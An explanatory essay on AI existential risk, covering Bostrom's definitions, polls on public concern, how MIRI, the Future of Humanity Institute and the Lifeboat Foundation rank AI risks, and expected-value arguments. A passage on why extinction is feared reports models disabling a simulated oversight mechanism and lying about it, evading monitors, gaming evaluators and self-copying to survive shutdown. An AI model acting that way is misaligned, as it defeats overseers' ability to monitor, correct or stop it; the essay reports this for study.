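# Public Fear, Existential-Risk Advocacy and the Ranking of AI Risks

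## What is in dispute and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the mid-twentieth century, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other pioneers of computing worried that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Since about 2000, a handful of research institutes and campaign groups have worked mainly on such dangers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that looks at many technological dangers besides AI. A common view in these circles is that even a modest chance of extinction outranks every lesser harm AI does. Critics answer that the people AI is already hurting should come first. Some people, including some advocates,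 also doubt that public fear can sustain a cause for long.

American polls from 2026 show where that doubt comes from. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, the survey behind The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that only 6% of registered voters put AI among their two top issues. The surveys differ in date, wording and sample, but these differences do not fully explain the gap, because it also appears within the earlier survey. There, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and nearly all of them left it out of their top two issues.

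### Existential, catastrophic and present harms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its current meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would be harmed). Victims can recover from or learn to live with an endurable harm, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples them beyond recovery.

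| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Existential risks fill the last cell. Bostrom defined them as risks that, if they happened, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his examples was a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, that turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem it was given. His 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording to the "premature extinction" of such life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable" development. The word "premature" excludes a species that dies out after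 a very long time, and "desirable" adds a judgement about which futures are worth having.

Much of the philosophical dispute is about that judgement. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters includes one in which human life continues but people never develop into "posthumanity", and a reader with no wish to become posthuman may not consider that a disaster. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres trace the early field to a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook, which looks to technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, and a later phase to longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to how much value the far future could hold. Someone who rejects both outlooks can still think extinction is the worst thing that could happen, but will find the rest of the definition harder to accept.

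Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) applied the term to anything that could bring "death and destruction on a global scale", as wars and plagues have done more than once. A world war fought with conventional weapons would qualify, but it would not be existential on Bostrom's grid because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom added that an endurable risk may still be horrifying.

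A pandemic engineered with the help of AI that killed several million people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies recovered. Bostrom classed the influenza epidemics and the Black Death as endurable for the same reason. Before the event, however, such a pandemic could still count as an existential risk. Bostrom's test was whether, on the best knowledge available at the time, there was some chance of a terminal outcome, and nobody planning for an engineered virus could be sure that it would stop at a few million deaths. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that an existential catastrophe can be defined ex post, by how things turn out, or ex ante, by how far an event lowers what one could reasonably expect of the future. Philosophers have not settled on either definition. On an ex ante definition, a pandemic that left governments too weak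 to prevent a nuclear war might qualify even if the war never came.

Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and injury to vulnerable users of chatbots. They also include fraud, as when a criminal clones a woman's voice and telephones her parents to ask for money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, although systematic figures on how common it is remain scarce. The term "lesser risks", which means lesser than extinction and not necessarily small, covers these harms and every future harm that falls short of the existential, such as a long fall in wages if machines come to do most paid work. It also covers the imagined pandemic, if humanity would recover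 from it.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. A clear case would be an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) copying itself to computers its developers could not reach and continuing to work after they ordered a shutdown. Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say it begins once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They also describe a grading by other researchers that includes a "bounded" loss of control, in which the damage is severe but people can still interrupt it. A loss of control therefore need not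 be existential, and an existential disaster could happen without one if a perfectly obedient system helped a murderous person design a virus.

### Why anyone thinks AI could cause extinction

The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict the result. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which a system can end up with goals its makers did not intend. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers correct more often. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored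 it and went to the old place. That mistake is harmless in a game, but the fear concerns systems capable enough to carry out long plans in the world. Uuk and colleagues explain that acquiring resources, staying in operation and resisting interference are useful steps towards almost any goal. A powerful system could therefore destroy what people need to live while pursuing some other goal, even if it had no aim of harming them.

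Developers would want to correct such a system before it got that far, but this too is difficult. Models have become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in the laboratory is weaker evidence than it was. When researchers gave models a goal to pursue "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. Penalising such conduct reduces it but can also produce a model that evades the monitor. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not cause a real loss of control. AI has advanced considerably since. Bengio and colleagues also found that experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible. Some sceptics think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

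### How large, how high, how persuasive

People arguing about AI and extinction often conflate three questions: how large the risk is, how it should rank against other harms, and what will persuade the public. Answering one does not settle the others.

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 experimental studies of properties that might contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and concluded that the evidence made it "weakly plausible". They meant this as a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence and warned against reading it as a probability. The evidence came from models available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation behind when they wrote. Their findings are about the size of the risk, or at least about how poorly anyone can measure it. They don't settle whether a regulator with one vacancy should hire a specialist in AI deception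 or in AI fraud. Uuk and colleagues advise continued investment in tests for loss of control without taking resources from risks that have stronger evidence, but this advice depends on further premises about how to act under uncertainty and how much an irreversible outcome should weigh.

Two officials could agree that the chance of extinction from AI this century is 1% and still disagree about how to rank that risk. One multiplies the 1% by the number of people alive and everyone who might yet be born, and ranks the risk above everything else. This is the argument from expected value, which adds up each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The other replies that no programme on offer would lower the 1%, while a known programme would halve the losses from fraud next year. Bostrom accepted part of the second official's point, writing that, other things equal, a risk is more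 serious if human action can change its probability.

Whether the public is persuaded of a risk is also separate from whether the risk is real. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The public didn't know about this, and its opinion could not have changed the physics, which turned out to rule the disaster out. Similarly, the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned show how widespread the worry is, but their answers are not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

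A correct ranking of risks also does not determine which message a campaigner should use. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves. An advocate who sincerely ranks loss of control first might still win more support by talking about misuse. The advocate could try this without changing any belief about the danger, though whether it would be honest or wise is a separate question. Conversely, if a message about extinction persuaded nobody, the size of the extinction risk would not change.

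### Concern and salience

The puzzle in the polls comes largely from treating concern and salience as the same measurement. Concern is what people say when a pollster asks whether a given risk worries them. Salience is how high an issue ranks when people name or order the problems that matter most to them. A person can be very concerned about AI, rents, the climate and crime all at once, but has to prioritize among them when answering a question about salience. The Argument's pollsters allowed respondents two top issues. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which voters named, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss.

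The wording of questions about concern also affects the results. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival while thinking it very unlikely, which helps explain how 73% in one survey and 27% in another can both be accurate.

People's concern can be sincere even when the issue has low salience for them. Discussing The Argument's results, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then shift fast. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to cause that shift. Advocates use the term "warning shot" for a crisis that alerts people while there is still time to act.

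### Why advocates want the public at all

Competition between AI companies is the first reason for groups worried about extinction to address the public as well as engineers and ministers. Bengio and colleagues note that companies under pressure to deploy quickly may cut back on safeguards that take time or money, and that most measures for managing AI risk are still voluntary. A law would bind every competitor in its jurisdiction, and legislators are more likely to pass one over the industry's objections if they think voters will approve.

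Advocates therefore bring polls to lawmakers. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) presents a survey of likely voters in contested House districts. After the survey, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy organisation, said that voters were sending a clear message and that legislation was needed now. Politicians also connect polls with legislation. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime.

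A poll of this kind makes it politically safer for a legislator to act, but it gives much less reason to fear the consequences of doing nothing. That fear depends more on salience, or how much the issue matters to people when they vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports a Republican pollster's finding that AI came last among the things that decided people's votes in the November 2026 midterm elections, at 1%, although respondents did list AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. Voters were decisive when they had a concrete question to vote on, and the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres. Those votes were not about extinction, but they put direct pressure on AI companies, which need data centres to train and run large models.

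Public support also brings in money. Non-profits pay their researchers and lobbyists largely out of donations, and a group with many small donors depends less on a few rich ones. Concern again helps less than support, since far more people will tell a pollster they are worried than will set up a monthly donation.

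## How MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation rank AI risks

MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation all hold that a disaster humanity cannot recover from is worse than any it can recover from. They disagree about how much of the risk of such a disaster comes from AI. MIRI now describes human extinction as the default consequence of building superintelligence, and works almost entirely on that risk. The Future of Humanity Institute studied AI as one of several possible causes of extinction, and the Lifeboat Foundation lists AI alongside asteroids, engineered viruses and attacks on the internet.

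### MIRI, from building AI to stopping it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky examined this assumption and decided it was completely wrong. Around 2003, MIRI turned to the problem of how to make a machine that is more capable than humans pursue goals that are good for people, which it then called Friendly AI and now calls alignment.

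Between about 2006 and 2012, MIRI's staff mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. In 2013, when it took its present name, the organisation began to focus on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", and the organisation spent the next two years looking for another plan.

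By 2023, MIRI's leaders had lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment before companies built superintelligence, but people outside the field were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. When Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, attended a US Senate forum on AI, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of.

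Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change in a footnote to the new strategy. Thiergart accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI was better at research than at public argument. Thiergart also expected technical evidence for government scientists and the companies' decision-makers to achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public.

In May 2024 MIRI said it wanted to persuade policymakers and their staff first, then the advisers they turn to, especially those with national security experience. It also wanted to reach the general public, to put pressure on elected politicians. It chose blunt language over coalition-building, against the advice of other advocates. It decided not to organise protests or other grass-roots work because it was not well suited to this work and other groups were making progress with it. MIRI's plan therefore depended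 on voters being worried enough to influence politicians, but did not involve recruiting them as members.

MIRI asks for an international agreement to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. It does not object to superintelligence as such, and wrote in the same strategy that never building it would be tragic and would waste a great deal of potential. This is close to Bostrom's view of what an existential catastrophe destroys.

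### Why MIRI gives little effort to present harms

MIRI ranks extinction first because it thinks extinction is likely. MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe is "extremely likely" unless governments act together to suspend frontier research. Someone who believes this does not need Bostrom's argument about the value of future generations, because the lives of people already here are enough to put extinction first. The ranking therefore depends on the accuracy of MIRI's estimate. A reader who thinks the chance is tiny would need another reason to rank extinction above fraud or unemployment.

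Timing also affects the ranking. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, would arrive. The median answer was nine years, though one researcher said 52. If AGI is about nine years away, problems that society can still work on afterwards can wait. MIRI says the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves alignment. A small organisation that believes this would see time spent on deepfakes as wasted.

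MIRI's leaders have also given more practical reasons for keeping extinction risk separate from other AI issues. In 2024 Yudkowsky told the news site Semafor, in a remark that MIRI repeated in its newsletter, that the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" should have a different name from that of making banks' AI systems lend fairly. His argument is about clarity and leaves room for other people to work on fair lending. Soares argues in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that advocates who lead with an issue they privately consider secondary will be unpersuasive, because their arguments won't quite make sense and listeners will think them confused or dishonest. He reports that elected officials respond far better to direct talk about superintelligence than to attempts to steer them towards deepfakes.

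Soares bases that last claim on his own experience of meetings and dinners, where nobody systematically compared the two approaches. Officials who agree to dine with the president of MIRI may also be unusually open to the subject. Even if Soares is right about what persuades officials, that does not show how the risks should rank.

MIRI has recently begun to cover lesser risks in its own publishing. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that covers jobs, robots, privacy and "slop", the low-quality material that AI systems produce in bulk. MIRI acknowledged that this might surprise its long-time readers, but hoped the wider coverage would attract people who had never thought about extinction and lead them to engage with its view of the long-term danger. This is compatible with Soares's advice as long as the writers give their honest opinions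 on each subject. It also means that MIRI now sees some value in starting with what readers already care about.

### MIRI's book, its budget and its donors

The largest test of MIRI's public strategy so far has been Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. It reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list, and its endorsers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. MIRI (2025) reported that interviews with the pair had drawn millions of views and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. It cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect with confidence, and that nobody yet knew how much of this would turn into action.

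MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, as it had expected. MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* records $378,000 from book sales and royalties that year, and $350,000 spent on advertising, up from $250 the year before. Spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million, while spending on research fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. These figures probably understate the move away from technical alignment, because MIRI counts most of its governance work, such as drafting a treaty, as research.

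MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2025. Contributions and grants brought in $2.3 million, or about 30% of that. Investments earned another $1.8 million, and MIRI covered much of the rest from its reserves. It could do this because of generous gifts in 2020 and 2021, which had also let it go six years without a fundraiser.

MIRI ran a fundraiser in December 2025 with a target of $6 million. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, added $1.6 million in matching money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported two further gifts from early 2026, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. These two donors and the fund supplied 89% of the combined $16.3 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

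MIRI projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and the rest for operations. It planned to expand its communications team of about seven, spend less time on new material and give more help to outsiders already warning their own audiences. Its governance researchers would turn their draft treaty into detailed legislative steps, such as rules for checking how companies use AI chips. By June they had published six papers, and MIRI had placed an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, asking the US government to lead a global halt.

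MIRI's autumn posts are more urgent. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and AI executives and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. In one memo, it disputes the idea that someone could simply unplug a rogue AI agent, arguing that agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control. MIRI also gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.

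### The Future of Humanity Institute and its wider list of dangers

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives the institute's mission as the study of humanity's "big-picture questions", including the worst dangers humanity faces. The institute's listed subjects included the ethics of human enhancement, prediction markets, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and anthropics (the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence). When the institute closed, 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* described it too narrowly, as an organisation focused on the existential risks of AI.

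In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, Bostrom tentatively ranked the sudden ways humanity might end by how probable he thought them. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

Six years later, the institute surveyed attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks for Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). Participants estimated the chance that each cause would kill at least a million people before 2100 and the chance that it would wipe out humanity. The median answers were as follows.

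| Cause | At least 1 million deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 0.03% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%, and AI tied for first among the individual causes. Participants thought a natural pandemic that killed a million people was six times as likely as an AI disaster on that scale, yet they rated AI a hundred times as likely as a natural pandemic to kill everyone. Although medians from separate questions can't strictly be divided by one another, the answers suggest that participants did not expect AI disasters to be common but expected a large share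 of them to kill everyone. A ranking by number of disasters would have put AI near the bottom of the same list.

The survey is weak evidence about the true probabilities. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to take such catastrophes more seriously than other experts do, and nobody could check their judgement against a record of past extinctions. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant them as zero. They warned readers to treat the results with caution and mentioned several biases that could have distorted them. Nanotechnology's place at the top also suggests that the answers depended heavily on what worried futurists at the time. The survey is reliable evidence that specialists in 2008 saw AI as one of several leading dangers, not clearly ahead of the rest.

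The Future of Humanity Institute gave lesser AI risks more attention than MIRI did, though they were never its main focus. Miles Brundage, then a researcher there, was the first author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by people from many institutions on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. Harms such as biased lending fell largely outside the institute's programme, which was about the future of the species. Bostrom argued that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost any other good, which gave a reason to leave such harms to others.

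The Future of Humanity Institute had a large influence for its size. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of an uncontrollable machine to a wide readership. The institute also advised the British Parliament and the United Nations, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the institute and later became independent.

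The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. It said it had faced growing "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. From 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* quotes a final report in which Sandberg, a senior researcher at the institute, described "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy". In its statement, the university called the decision difficult, thanked the researchers and said that others at Oxford would probably continue to work in the field. It gave no reason for the closure, so the only detailed account comes from the institute's side.

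Lack of money or public interest does not seem to have been the problem. Elon Musk had helped fund the institute, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supported MIRI, recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years. The faculty made its decision on contracts about a year after the release of ChatGPT, when politicians and newspapers were discussing AI and extinction more than ever before. The institute could not benefit from that interest because it could neither hire staff nor accept new money.

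### The Lifeboat Foundation and its shields

Eric Klien set up the Lifeboat Foundation in the United States in the early 2000s. It aims to encourage scientific progress while helping humanity survive existential risks and the misuse of powerful technologies. The foundation uses Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk and reasons that people have to act before disasters happen because some will leave no survivors. It calls its programmes to prevent such events "shields" and those to help civilisation live through them "preservers".

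Insofar as the Lifeboat Foundation ranks risks by urgency, it does not put AI first. Its website describes 12 current programmes, including AIShield, AsteroidShield, a plan for bunkers large enough to bring up children in, and a project on slowing human ageing. An undated brochure does not list AIShield among the current programmes, though it mentions robotics and AI among the technologies that people might misuse. In its text on nanotechnology, the foundation describes biological weapons and emerging disease as probably the "most immediate danger facing life on earth".

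A portfolio of this kind hedges against uncertainty about which disaster will come. Some items also protect against several dangers. A self-sufficient space colony, for example, could survive an asteroid, a plague or a nuclear war on Earth. The approach works less well for AI, because a superintelligence trying to acquire the resources of the solar system, as in Bostrom's example, might not leave a space colony or a bunker alone.

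The Lifeboat Foundation's fullest statement on AI is *AIShield*, a discussion paper by Bach, Berleant and Potapov, members of its scientific advisory board. They describe three ways an AGI could do great harm. Its makers could give it malevolent goals, it could turn on people out of human-like emotions, or it could cause a disaster while pursuing a goal that sounded good. An AGI told to eradicate malaria, for example, might do so by eradicating all mammals. They consider this third danger the most important and complain that too little research has gone into it.

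Elsewhere, however, the same paper gives priority to stopping people from deliberately giving AI malevolent goals. It argues that people are already working to prevent rogue AI because Musk and others have drawn attention to it, just as worry about the millennium bug helped to prevent a computer failure in 2000. The two passages can be reconciled if the first is about the size of a danger and the second about where additional work would do most good, but the paper doesn't make that distinction. It also states that nobody can assign probabilities, high or low, to what happens after machines overtake people. Without probabilities, the dangers can't be ranked by expected value, and the paper instead offers a list of things to guard against.

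Some harms on that list resemble present ones. Bach and colleagues worry that robots could replace human company, strip the Earth of resources or leave people with no need to work. They include these harms because each might lead to the collapse of society or the decline of the species, so job loss matters to their argument mainly as a possible first step towards those outcomes. They also recommend giving AGIs the same rights as humans, partly in the hope that AGIs will treat humans the same way.

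Lifeboat's AIShield supports MIRI's proposal for Friendly AI and claims that every dollar spent on creating it could benefit an almost uncountable number of intelligent beings. Lifeboat still recommends funding this work, but MIRI now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligent machine. Lifeboat's endorsement is therefore not good evidence that it has examined MIRI's present position and agrees with it.

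The Lifeboat Foundation has far less effect on research than MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. It took its central definition from Bostrom and its main AI proposal from MIRI, and AIShield contains no original experiments or formal analysis. Its boards consist of volunteers, some of whom have academic careers elsewhere, and membership does not commit them to every programme. Its budget is small, and it is advertising on its website for one person to handle everything from financial paperwork to cleaning the headquarters.

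### Who has paid for the work

| | MIRI | Future of Humanity Institute | Lifeboat Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Since 2000 | 2005 to 2024 | Since the early 2000s |
| Place of AI | Almost its whole programme | One of several extinction risks | One of 12 programmes |
| Lesser AI risks | Secondary, with some news coverage to attract readers | Some work on misuse and governance | Included where they might lead to collapse |
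| Main work | Outreach and treaty proposals | Academic research | Discussion papers and online projects |
| Main support | A few very large donors | Large grants and gifts | Volunteers and a small budget |

MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation have not relied on donations from a frightened public. The Future of Humanity Institute depended on large grants and on the consent of a university faculty. Lifeboat has kept going for two decades by remaining very small, so its survival is weak evidence about whether such donations could fund a larger organisation.

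MIRI is the best test because it has deliberately set out to alarm people and publishes its accounts. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names 12 donors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000, five of whom invest in or develop cryptocurrencies. When its December 2025 fundraiser fell short, MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices might have been part of the reason. Its income may depend more on the cryptocurrency market than on public opinion.

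The 350 people who contributed to the fundraiser were hardly representative of the public. They gave about $5,000 each on average, and returning donors supplied 62% of the money. The 195 new donors gave roughly $685,000. Even if the book and its publicity had frightened all of them into giving, their gifts would have made up only about 4% of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised that winter.

Financial accounts do not show why donors gave, and Moskovitz and the other large donors may well have given because they believe that AI could kill them. But an organisation that depends on such gifts needs to convince a handful of rich people and keep them convinced, which it could do even if most voters lost interest.

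## The case for putting extinction first

Unlike MIRI's case, which depends on extinction being likely, a more general argument puts extinction first even if the chance is small. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human extinction would be far worse than any harm people could recover from.
2. The chance that AI will cause it is not negligible.
3. People can lower that chance.
4. Few people are working on it, so additional effort achieves a lot.
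5. The next dollar or researcher should therefore go to reducing extinction risk before any lesser risk.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, however terrible extinction would be, that is no reason to fund a programme that cannot make it less likely.

### Two programmes at the same price

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A will certainly save 10,000 lives. Programme B will lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, for example from 1% to 0.999%. Counting only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, Programme B saves 82,000 lives in expectation (8.2 billion divided by 100,000), about eight times as many as Programme A.

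The ranking reverses if Programme B is less effective than its designers think and cuts the risk by less than about 1.2 in a million (10,000 lives divided by 8.2 billion). A cut of 1 in a million, for instance, saves only 8,200 expected lives, compared with 10,000 under Programme A. Nobody knows how to measure the difference in risk on which the choice depends.

Counting future generations makes the gap far wider. In his 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom assumed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, that allows for 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. This is his most conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlements and minds that run on computers.

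| | People alive today | Bostrom's 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by Programme A | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected lives saved by Programme B | 82,000 | 100 billion |
| Cut in risk at which the programmes tie | 1.2 in a million | 1 in a trillion |

### How much worse extinction is than other disasters

Bostrom's 2013 article quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference as the one between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for a billion years.

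A decade earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had used the same idea to settle whether people who care about the far future should want faster or safer technology. He argued that safety matters more, even though he estimated that more than ten trillion potential human lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the nearby galaxies. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

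Many people reject the assumption that a possible person's life counts like an actual one. They hold that someone who never exists loses nothing. Bostrom considered this position in 2003 and calculated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each existing person. He placed that loss in the same range as world poverty and disease, and called existential risk "very important" on this view but not completely dominating. In the example, people who hold this view would ignore the 100 billion but still have to count the 82,000.

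Some reasons to prevent extinction also don't involve counting possible people. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. This view could persuade someone who finds the arithmetic repellent, but an official couldn't use it to work out how many lives from Programme A the project is worth.

Caring only about people now alive can even count against Programme B if it works by slowing AI down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. On that assumption, launching it would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone exceeded about 97%. Some 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a twelve-hour delay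 would lead to about as many deaths as Programme B prevents.

The 97% figure comes from a choice between launching at once and never launching, and it depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the figure would fall to about 33%. When Bostrom allows safety research to lower the danger over time, waiting is often the better choice in his model, though usually for less than ten years. A person who gives no weight to future generations could therefore support safety research and still oppose the long halt that MIRI wants.

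Even people who value future generations may have ways to help them other than preventing extinction. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first depends on the assumption that the future will be either very good or catastrophic. If many possible futures fall in between, improving a surviving civilisation could be worth as much as making its survival more likely.

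### If the danger never goes away

The 10^16 figure is based on the assumption that if humanity escapes extinction now, it will survive for most of the next billion years. Thorstad (2023) disputes this in *High risk, low reward*. People who think extinction is likely this century usually blame powerful new technology, and later centuries will have even more powerful technology. If the risk stays high, a civilisation saved today will probably not last long.

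Thorstad's simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive for only a few more centuries. Lowering this century's risk by an amount *f* is worth *f* × *v* / *r*, which at 20% is five times what it would be worth if only the present century counted. If each century is worth 8.2 billion lives, Programme B saves 410,000 expected lives at a 20% risk, far fewer than 100 billion, and 82 million at a 0.1% risk. So someone who expects a more dangerous future should place less value on a given cut in today's risk.

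People who believe the present risk is high can escape this result if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control that power. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% daily chance of death. If the danger will last only a weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive. But over a year you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time you have. The table shows the value he calculates, in centuries of human life, for a programme that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

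| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The programme has enormous value only if the perils end soon and the world afterwards is very safe. Thorstad finds little reason to expect either. He doubts, for example, that colonists on Mars would be safe from a machine that had taken control of the Earth. In a footnote, however, he leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the perils, perhaps through a single system that controls civilisation and can manage every other danger. That is a large omission for a debate about AI, because some people who fear superintelligence also expect a safe one to do this.

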